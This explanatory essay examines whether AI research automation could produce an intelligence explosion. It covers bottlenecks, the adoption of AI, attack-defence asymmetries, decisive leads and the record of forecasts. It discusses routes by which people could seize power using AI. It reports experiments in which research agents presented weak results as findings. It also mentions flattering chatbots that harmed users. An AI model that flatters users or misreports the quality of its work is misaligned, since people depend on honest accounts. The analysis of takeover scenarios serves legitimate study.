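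Amdahl's law treats every task as indispensable. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), plenty of one kind of work can partly make up for a shortage of another. If AI can do a fraction α of the tasks and people concentrate on the rest, unlimited computing raises research capacity to at most

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−s))

times that of the people alone, where s is the elasticity of substitution between tasks and lies below 1. With α at 90 per cent, the limit is 10-fold if s is zero and 100-fold if s is 0.5. A few stubborn tasks are a much weaker brake if researchers can partly work around them.

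The limit also rises as AI learns more tasks. If the share of tasks left to people halves every six months, a tenfold limit becomes 640-fold after three years. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field of research makes other fields more productive and higher economic output pays for more research. In this model, bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if tasks are automated fast enough. In one simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation of other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. Ord's minimum generation time would rule out infinite growth, but growth could still accelerate steeply.

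This result describes what could happen in principle. Chan and colleagues point out that there is no good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment that suggests where to look for bottlenecks. The team obtained the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional credit for experiments. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have found the answers online. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any submission.

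The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with ideas much like those of the human researchers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. AI reviewers raised many of the objections the authors later made, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research. They left more than half of the model budget unspent.

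Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, but developers have released stronger models since. Chan and colleagues also cite contrary evidence, including studies in which AI predicted better than human experts which research ideas would work. An automated system has also written a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because peer review is inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

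The failures that Kirgis and colleagues observed were mostly of judgement, which makes it hard to estimate how much they would slow progress. Perhaps a person could have rescued each project with an hour's advice a day. If so, one researcher could supervise many projects, and the need for people would slow progress only slightly. But if good judgement comes only from doing much of the work oneself, AI would save researchers far less time.

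Checking the results could also hold up the research. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90 per cent of pull requests to AI, yet output per developer had only about doubled. He, Agarwal and colleagues regard this gain as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average, because the company placed no limits on AI use.

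The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. Automated review soon covered more of the code than human review, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse did not rise, although that counts only the mistakes somebody noticed. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of more than a thousand developers, found no support for the idea that automated review removes the difficulties caused by the volume of AI-written code.

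Human review of research is an unusual bottleneck because a company can remove it by reviewing less. An AI company in a race would be under pressure to do so. Chan and colleagues warn that people who withdraw from the work could lose the opportunity and the expertise to find problems in the next system. A forecast that relies on careful human review to slow a takeoff therefore depends partly on how patient companies will be.

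### Data and feedback from the world

Developers trained earlier language models mostly on internet text and on examples written by people. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that outperform them.

In mathematics and programming, developers have found a way around this. A model attempts a problem many times, a computer checks each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. The model produces its own training data, and the checks are fast, cheap and hard to dispute. If one check takes a minute, one machine can do about 10,000 in a week.

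Biology rarely offers quick, reliable checks. If a test requires growing cells for a week, each culture yields one result in that time, and the next culture may give a different answer. A laboratory can grow a thousand cultures side by side, but it still has to wait a week for the results. Advances in biology may therefore depend on feedback that is slower, noisier and more expensive than in fields with such checks.

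AI research has both kinds of feedback. An agent can change a training program and see within hours whether a small model learns faster. But it may take months to learn whether a research question was worth asking, and even then experts often disagree. Developers can therefore give a model much more practice at engineering than at choosing research directions. This may be one reason why the agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues could do the engineering but not choose a good direction.

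Cunningham and colleagues mention the more optimistic argument that most improvements in algorithms let a model learn more from the same data. If so, the software loop would ease the data shortage as it ran, though it would help less in fields where nobody has collected the necessary data.

### Time that cannot be compressed

Some research takes a long time however many researchers there are. Chan and colleagues identify training runs, which can take three months or more, as probably the most important case. More efficient software can shorten them, but a shorter run gives up some of the improvement the model could have had. If efficiency doubles, for example, a company can train an equally good model in half the time or a better one in the same time. Developers can also keep improving a finished model without retraining it from scratch, though nobody knows how far that can go.

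The economist Phil Trammell describes a more general limit in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). The standard model allows for duplicated work, but it still implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. In practice, extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. Trammell points out that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

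The feedback could slow in part because many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Suppose a line of research needs eight experiments of one week each, and researchers design each one in light of the last. A million researchers could pursue other lines at the same time, but this one would still take eight weeks. They could finish it in one week by running every experiment that the earlier results might call for, all at once. But if each experiment had three possible results, that would take 3,280 experiments instead of eight, which a company short of chips could rarely run.

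Coordination is the other part, and automated researchers have an advantage here because new copies can start with everything their colleagues know and share experiment logs instantly. Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

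In Trammell's model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the technology for using it in parallel. If that technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard model's conclusions still hold. If it lags somewhat, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it lags far enough, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

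Estimates of r can't distinguish these cases because they come from a period when the number of researchers grew moderately. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested the underlying models only against growth of a few per cent a year. The number of researchers in the United States took seventy years to grow 100-fold, whereas automated research could bring the same increase in months or years. Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, and he mainly criticizes forecasts of when it will happen.

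### Small losses at every step

Several moderate bottlenecks could together stop the feedback loop, even if none would do so alone. Cunningham and colleagues calculate a loop's strength by multiplying the strengths of its links, so losses compound. Suppose Burtsev's reproduction number would be 1.39 if every improvement fed fully into the next system. If shortages of computing, human checks and slow training each let through 85 per cent of the gain, the number falls to 0.85 and the loop fades. If each lets through 90 per cent, the number is 1.01 and the loop barely sustains itself. Nobody can currently measure these losses well enough to tell the two cases apart.

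Nathan Lambert, a language model researcher, calls his version of this objection "lossy self-improvement". He argues that AI helps improve AI, but too much of the gain is lost along the way to produce runaway progress. According to METR, he reserves "recursive self-improvement" for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, while other writers use it for any feedback at all. Some of the apparent disagreement is therefore about words. For example, Lambert can accept that AI writes most of a company's code and still deny that recursive self-improvement has begun.

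A feedback loop that fades can still produce a fast takeoff if the initial jump in research labour is large enough. Sceptics must also argue that the jump would be small, and shortages of computing support that claim better than diminishing returns do. In the earlier example of a weak loop, 27 times as much labour made progress ten times as fast. If the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour (σ) is 0.5 and computing has a weight of one half, the same increase in labour raises research effort only 1.9-fold and makes progress 1.6 times as fast. This argument fails if computing and labour are good substitutes.

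Cunningham and colleagues add that shortages of electricity or capital could slow the growth in computing that past progress in algorithms has depended on. But two of them write in their note for METR that they don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming. The bottlenecks probably justify expecting a slower takeoff than the standard model predicts, but not ruling out a fast one.

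### Which bottlenecks give notice

Training time is the easiest bottleneck to anticipate, at least from inside a company, because developers plan long runs in advance. Data shortages are also fairly predictable. Researchers can estimate how much text exists and how quickly training uses it up, and they can list the fields where a computer can check an answer. But they can't know beforehand whether the skills models learn in those fields will carry over to others.

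A shortage of computing for experiments would also be detectable before it became severe. The queue for chips would grow as a company added agents, and results from small models would more often fail to hold for large ones. Outsiders would see neither unless companies reported them. Chan et al. and Cunningham et al. both want companies to disclose how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour. This would at least allow a better estimate of σ than one based on an assumed share of one third.

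Trammell proposes a direct test of the limits on parallel work. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how much each group achieves in a fixed time. They could find the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools. Results from a thousand agents would still be weak evidence of how a million would perform.

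Tasks that resist automation are the hardest obstacle to anticipate, because a task that takes little time today can take up most of it later. Suppose that choosing what to investigate takes 2 per cent of researchers' time and AI speeds up everything else a hundredfold. That one task then takes two-thirds of the time and limits the overall gain to 34-fold. A survey of how researchers spend their time today would not show that the task would become so important. If AI later speeds up that task a hundredfold too, the overall gain jumps from 34-fold to 100-fold, although the task was only 2 per cent of the original work.

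## How quickly capabilities turn into consequences

An AI company could overcome all of these obstacles and compress years of AI progress into months, yet most people might still do the same jobs and visit the same hospitals afterward. That would be a fast capability takeoff with a slow impact takeoff. A new ability could take decades to produce some effects and days to produce others, because different effects require different steps.

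Four steps commonly come between a capability and its consequences. People need access to the model, and they have to adopt it, which often means rearranging their work. Some effects also require physical production, and some require a regulator's permission.

| Effect | Access | Adoption | Physical production | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new drug reaches patients | A drug company needs the model | Doctors have to prescribe the drug | Factories have to make it | Regulators require clinical trials |
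| AI does most of a country's office work | Nearly every employer needs it | Millions of workplaces have to reorganise | Data centres have to run enough copies | Some professions require a licensed person |
| An AI company speeds up its own research | Immediate | One company | None at first | Usually none |
| Criminals break into a hospital's computers | They need a public or stolen model | One small group | None | None |

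People who expect a slow impact takeoff are usually thinking of effects like the first two, and people who expect a fast one are often thinking of the last two.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case that AI's effects will come slowly. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and the spread of those products through society. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and they expect the economic transformation to take decades.

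Electric power barely affected productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners saved little by putting electric motors into an otherwise unchanged factory. The large gains came only when they redesigned their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

Developing a product can also be slow if mistakes are harmful. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars collected better data, but it took more than two decades because they had to learn without endangering people. In medicine, a tool for predicting sepsis performed well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics,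 so in the tests it relied partly on doctors having spotted the illness first.

Narayanan and Kapoor claim their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because the benefits and risks come mainly from using AI rather than developing it. On this view, a fast capability takeoff would still leave society time to regulate each use as it appeared.

One weakness of the comparison with electricity is that an electric motor could not help plan the new factory, while AI can read a company's documents, connect its old software and train its staff. A capable enough system might take over a job as a new employee does, without the employer reorganising anything. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that organisations leave much of what they know unwritten, that each may have to learn separately, and that privacy concerns limit what they can share. These are good reasons to expect delays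 with today's systems. But the historical cases can't show that the delays would persist however capable AI becomes, because no earlier technology could do so much of the adapting itself.

### What the adoption figures show

So far, adoption figures fit the normal-technology view. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports that 18 per cent of American firms used AI in at least one business function around the end of 2025. The share reached 22 per cent about eight months later, according to the Minneapolis Federal Reserve's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). Over the same eight months, a time horizon that doubles every three months would grow more than sixfold.

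Adoption looks faster by other measures. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the first figure from 18 to 32 per cent, because large firms are more likely to use AI. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that about 41 per cent of individuals in another survey were using generative AI for work in November 2025. But many people use it only occasionally. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

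Comparisons with earlier years are difficult because in November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI to produce goods or services and began asking whether they used it in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). However, firms have become good at predicting their own adoption over short periods. TechInformed reports that in late 2025 just over 20 per cent of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

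Using AI doesn't necessarily make a firm more profitable. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit did not rise.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) offer an explanation from software development in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table shows the combined effect of adopting three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

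| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Code commits rose by 180 per cent, but releases by only 30 per cent. People still had to review the code and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage. In a constant-elasticity production function with equal weights, this means that even unlimited AI-written code would raise a single stage's output by only 26 per cent if human effort stayed the same.

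Customer uptake was another limit. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace. Either many of the extra apps were poor, or people needed more time to find them.

The contrast between 180 and 30 per cent is slightly unfair. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents cannot release software directly. Excluding those agents, commits rose by 140 per cent, which is still far above 30. The study also leaves out software that companies write for internal use, a more important limitation for judging a takeoff. Such software includes an AI company's research code, which can speed up work on the company's next model without ever reaching a customer.

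### Effects that need little adoption

Adoption inside an AI company can be very fast. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, went on paternity leave in November 2025 and returned in late February. He recalls in *Import AI 458* (2026) that some of his colleagues had stopped writing code by the time he returned and were managing the work of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. The share of American firms using AI stayed between 17 and 20 per cent from mid-December to early May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

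Clark has a commercial interest in describing his company's product as powerful, but his account is consistent with the high share of AI-written code that Anthropic reports. The company's staff understand the models, their work is mostly digital, and they can change how they work without a customer's approval. Slow adoption elsewhere would hold back their research mainly by limiting revenue for more chips.

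Narayanan and Kapoor accept that cyberattackers do not have to go through slow organisational adoption, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026). Their optimism about misuse depends on a separate argument that defenders can benefit from AI as much as attackers do and that society can become more resilient. They also left military AI out of their 2025 essay because it involves classified capabilities and needs a different analysis. Their claim that the speed of AI progress hardly matters is therefore much stronger for the economy than for security.

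Seizing power with AI may or may not require others to adopt it. Chan and colleagues warn that people with secret access to the best systems could use them to persuade key decision-makers, which would require no adoption by anyone else. They also warn that automating the functions of the state could reduce the number of people whose cooperation a would-be dictator needs. This second route does depend on adoption, since a government that still relies on human soldiers and officials needs them to obey. Slow adoption would therefore give some protection against a takeover through automation, but very little against one through secret persuasion.

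### When threats speed up more than defences

The damage from an attack also depends on how quickly people can respond. Forethought uses the term "asymmetric acceleration" for the problem that technology speeds up more than people and institutions do. Chan and colleagues apply the same idea to threats and defences. If a defence requires more physical work than the threat does, AI may speed up the threat more.

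Vaccines are a clear example, because people have to make and deliver them while the virus spreads by itself. Suppose an outbreak begins with 100 cases and doubles every week, and a vaccine takes 60 days to design and another 300 to test, manufacture and administer. If AI cuts the design time to one day, the vaccine is ready after 301 days instead of 360, only 16 per cent sooner. Unchecked, the outbreak would pass 100 million cases in 20 weeks, less than halfway through the wait, although real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or avoid each other. Even a perfect design tool could save only one more day, while spare factories and faster trials could save months.

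Narayanan and Kapoor point out that attackers face physical obstacles too, since they have to obtain materials, get access to specialised equipment and learn practical skills that are hard to pick up from a text. The defenders' disadvantage is therefore greatest after someone has released a virus. Before that, screening synthetic biology orders can stop an attacker at a stage that AI does little to shorten.

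Cyber security is more balanced because attackers and defenders both work on computers. Narayanan and Kapoor note that automated tools have been better than people at finding certain software flaws for years. Both sides could use these tools freely, and defenders also had deeper access to their own systems. Murphy and Stone (2025) give a more recent example in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*. Google used AI to find a flaw in the database software SQLite, and the flaw was fixed before the affected version was released.

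A software fix protects only those who install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. Suppose attackers need 20 days to turn a published fix into a working attack, and a hospital needs 30 days to test the fix on its equipment and install it. The hospital is then exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' work to one day and the hospital works no faster, it is exposed for 29 days. A technology company that installs every fix within hours is not exposed in either case.

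AI could therefore make the most advanced companies safer while making hospitals less safe. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk. They recall that early internet attacks briefly upset the balance between attackers and defenders, until browsers, operating systems and patching practices improved. In a fast takeoff, attackers might gain several new abilities before the slower organisations had adapted to the first.

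### How a small lead could become decisive

A similar imbalance could develop between rivals. Software efficiency doubles every four and a half months on the figures Chan and colleagues use. At that rate, a company four months behind the leader has software a little over half as efficient, which is a manageable disadvantage. If both companies progressed ten times as fast and the follower stayed four months behind, the leader's efficiency would double almost nine times in those four months, making its software about 470 times as efficient as the follower's. If diminishing returns slowed the leader down instead, the efficiency gap would narrow even though the follower was still four months behind.

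Even a gap of that size is decisive only if the leader can use it before the follower catches up. A cyberattack might take weeks, so a four-month lead could be enough. New warships take years to build, so the follower would have equally good designs long before the first ship was ready. Chan and colleagues also mention cyberspace as an area where a state could turn a modest lead into a decisive one. A rival could still retaliate with the nuclear weapons it already has, unless the leader found a way to disable them. The fear of falling behind could be dangerous in itself, because it gives rivals a reason to threaten or attack the leader while they still can.

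Open-weight models help keep leads short. Their developers publish the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone with enough computing power can run or modify it. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that these models lag the best closed ones by four months. A short lag spreads power, because a company that tried to exploit an exclusive ability would soon face others with the same ability. But criminals also get the ability four months later, so defenders can't rely for long on a company keeping its model from criminals.

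If a takeoff made AI progress ten times faster, an open-weight model that still lagged by four months would be behind by more than three years of progress at today's pace. The lag would be longer still if the leading company used each model internally before releasing it. Three months of internal use, for instance, would put the open-weight model seven months behind the company's best model. Followers also learn from published research, and Narayanan and Kapoor see signs that companies are becoming less open. Today's short lag is therefore weak evidence that power would stay widely spread during an intelligence explosion.

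### Calm statistics during a takeoff

The American economy looked ordinary in the spring of 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in May that growth was average and unemployment was below 5 per cent. The journalist Derek Thompson observed that employment and wages were still rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had recently seemed vulnerable to automation. All three think this is what to expect from a normal technology, although Thompson is much more worried than the other two about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

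The economy might look just as ordinary in the first months of a fast capability takeoff. OpenAI and Anthropic together have annualized revenue of somewhat over $100 billion, while the United States produces about $30 trillion a year. If their revenue doubled, the increase would equal roughly 0.3 per cent of American output, and a breakthrough that they used only in their own research might add no revenue at first. The Census Bureau's figure might not rise either, because it measures the share of firms that use AI at all. A firm that replaces a simple chatbot with a system that runs its accounts still counts once.

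An economist might think it equally likely that a takeoff has or hasn't begun inside the AI companies. Suppose she sees a 95 per cent chance of calm economic statistics if it hasn't begun and an 80 per cent chance if it has. If the statistics are calm, she should lower her estimate that a takeoff has begun from 50 per cent to 46 per cent. Calm statistics are good evidence of how AI has affected the economy so far, but very weak evidence of what the newest systems can do.

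Some effects may also reach people without appearing in economic data. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor note that the popularity of AI companions and the psychological harm that flattering chatbots have done to some users surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened. Individuals can start using a chatbot in minutes, so these effects may come long before any change in productivity.

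Unused capability can build up during a long period in which AI has little visible effect. If AI could do half of a country's office work but employers used it for only a twentieth of that work, adoption could rise tenfold without any further improvement in AI. Adoption might rise gradually, as it did with electricity. But a recession that forced employers to cut costs, or one competitor that showed how to reorganise the work, could bring years of delayed change within a few months, perhaps long after the capability takeoff had ended.

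## How well AI progress has been forecast so far

People who want to prepare for a takeoff before it has visible effects have to rely on forecasts, and how far they should trust them depends partly on how accurate earlier ones were. AI forecasters use three methods. They can extend a trend, such as the doubling of METR's time horizon. They can survey many well-informed people and take the median answer. Or they can model how AI speeds up AI research and calculate the result. The methods overlap in practice, because experts extend trends in their heads and every model needs some inputs that nobody has measured.

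### Predictions for 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares what happened with the median forecasts from an AI Digest survey, which 421 people answered around the start of 2025. The AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X. They were not a typical group, since half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

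| Quantity | At the time of the survey | Forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: AI research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
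| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The first two forecasts were almost exact. The FrontierMath one was easier, though, because some respondents probably already knew that OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best score from 2 to 24 per cent.

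The other forecasts were too low on Cybench and revenue, too high on SWE-bench, and much too high on public concern. Epoch AI suspects that respondents underestimated Cybench scores because they did not extend the existing trend and thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores. Many respondents did extend the revenue trend, but they assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, and it grew almost fivefold.

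So no single correction would have fixed the forecasts. Doubling every figure, on the assumption that people always underestimate AI, would have made the revenue forecast nearly right but raised the forecast for public concern to 4 per cent, more than six times the actual figure.

### Trends that steepen

Scores rose even faster on Tier 4, a harder set of FrontierMath problems. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 per cent 14 months later, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores come from different versions of the test, because in June 2026 Epoch released a corrected set with 43 Tier 4 problems instead of 50, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Some early failures may therefore have been good answers to faulty problems, but that could explain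 only part of the rise.

A forecast that extends a trend depends on which years the forecaster includes. In two years, METR's time horizon would grow 11-fold at the older pace, but 52-fold if it doubled every 4.2 months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gives the faster rate for the 80 per cent horizon. The institute also found that the newest models were ahead of the trend on its own cyber tasks.

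In March 2025, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and its risks, extrapolated the trend to the end of 2026, and some readers accused him of believing company hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concludes that his numbers were too low.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with about 60 superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting world events, and about 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts disagree widely and that most of their forecasts are far less extreme than company leaders' warnings.

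AI has already overtaken some expert predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent. But as one reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

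In April 2026 METR's 80 per cent time horizon stood at 1.5 hours, and the panel's median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling every seven months, a return to the older pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

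An earlier group of forecasters did worse on mathematics. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. One such surprise is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because unlikely events do sometimes happen, but several misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to luck.

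The panel nevertheless expects AGI to be decades away. The median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they do, expects this to happen in 2050. Superforecasters, on the same condition, expect it in 2047. People often quote the 2050 figure without the condition, but the median expert's two answers together imply about a 40 per cent chance by 2050, rising to 50 per cent in the late 2050s.

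The panel's definition of AGI is also demanding. An AI system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. It must be on sale, so a company that used such a system only for its own research could go through an entire takeoff before the definition was met.

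Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from anyone who wants to take part, gives earlier dates. In late July 2026 it showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. But its AGI dates had moved later during part of the period when benchmark scores were beating expectations. The two trends can be consistent, because a forecaster can be impressed by the scores and still decide that they mean less than they seemed to.

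Forecasters outside the panel have often predicted faster progress than occurred. *2025 in AI predictions* lists one who gave a 60 per cent chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems, during 2025. None did. The median expert on the panel gave the same 60 per cent chance to AI solving such a problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. If other mathematicians confirm the proof, the forecast for 2025 was about a year too early, and the panel allowed far more time than AI needed.

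Todd finds that company leaders were slightly too optimistic over the past 18 months, while superforecasters and the public were the most pessimistic. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders promised within 6 months arrived within 6 to 18 months. This record is better than sceptics would expect, but the leaders have some control over what their companies build and when they release it.

### What researchers think, and why they disagree

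A median does not show why people answered as they did. To find out, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI would speed up AI research, whether the researchers expected an intelligence explosion, which milestones would indicate one, and what companies and governments should do.

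Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself repeatedly, but 16 interviews included doubts about explosive growth, mostly because of technical constraints such as a shortage of compute. Most company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated research through gradual improvements, while academics more often thought it would need new ideas.

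Each side explained the other's view. Company staff said they had watched earlier objections fail one after another. Academics pointed to decades of broken promises about AI, and some interviewees noted that people who believe in rapid progress tend to join the companies, which have investors to impress. One PhD student said that an academic who raises the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Both groups therefore have reasons for their views that are unrelated to the evidence, so agreement within either group supports its view less than it seems to.

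About one in seven of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited took part, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject, so the sample can't show what share of AI researchers expect an explosion. But one prediction from the interviews has held up so far. Fifteen interviewees distinguished between carrying out research and choosing good ideas, and many expected choosing ideas to be harder for AI. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 failed in this way.

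### AI 2027 and its grades

The best-known forecast based on a causal mechanism is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional company fully automates coding early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of that year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, the team estimated how much each kind of AI help would speed up research. Most of the estimates were modest, but the gains compound, and together they produced a takeoff of about a year.

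FutureSearch, which contributed to the forecasts, expected the same events much later because real experiments can take weeks, months or years. The authors never meant the scenario as a firm prediction. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the authors, says they wanted it to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed. Its dates matched lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing.

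In early 2026 the authors graded themselves. For each number in the scenario, they estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the story. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at about 65 per cent, which the authors raised to about 75 per cent in July. The items behind the average varied widely:

| Quantity | *AI 2027* | What happened |
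|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Gap between the leading company and its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The average depends on how the authors combined the predictions. They averaged within categories first because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute. In the first grading, a plain average of all 15 would have been 75 per cent, and the median would have been 84 per cent.

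The time horizon was even harder to grade. It was growing at 104 per cent of the pace in a central run of the authors' model, but at only 66 per cent of the pace on their published graph, because the graph contained an error. People who remember only the graph will think the forecast was too fast, but the underlying model was about right.

Kokotajlo wrote a similar forecast in 2021, covering the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges it remarkably accurate, though it contained some mistakes. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than he expected, but the wave of AI propaganda he predicted did not arrive. He expected an ability too late and its effect on society too soon, much as the AI Digest respondents did with hacking and public concern.

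### Does a record from steady progress count?

The most serious objection to relying on any of these records is that forecasters earned them while AI progress was fairly steady, and a takeoff would change how progress works. For example, a forecaster who thinks fully automated research would slow down and one who thinks it would accelerate can both predict the same benchmark scores, and earn the same grade, while people still do most of the research.

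The AI Digest survey supports the objection. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than people who expected them later. Epoch AI explains that forecasters can agree about next year's scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Lifland and the economist Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades, differ in this way.

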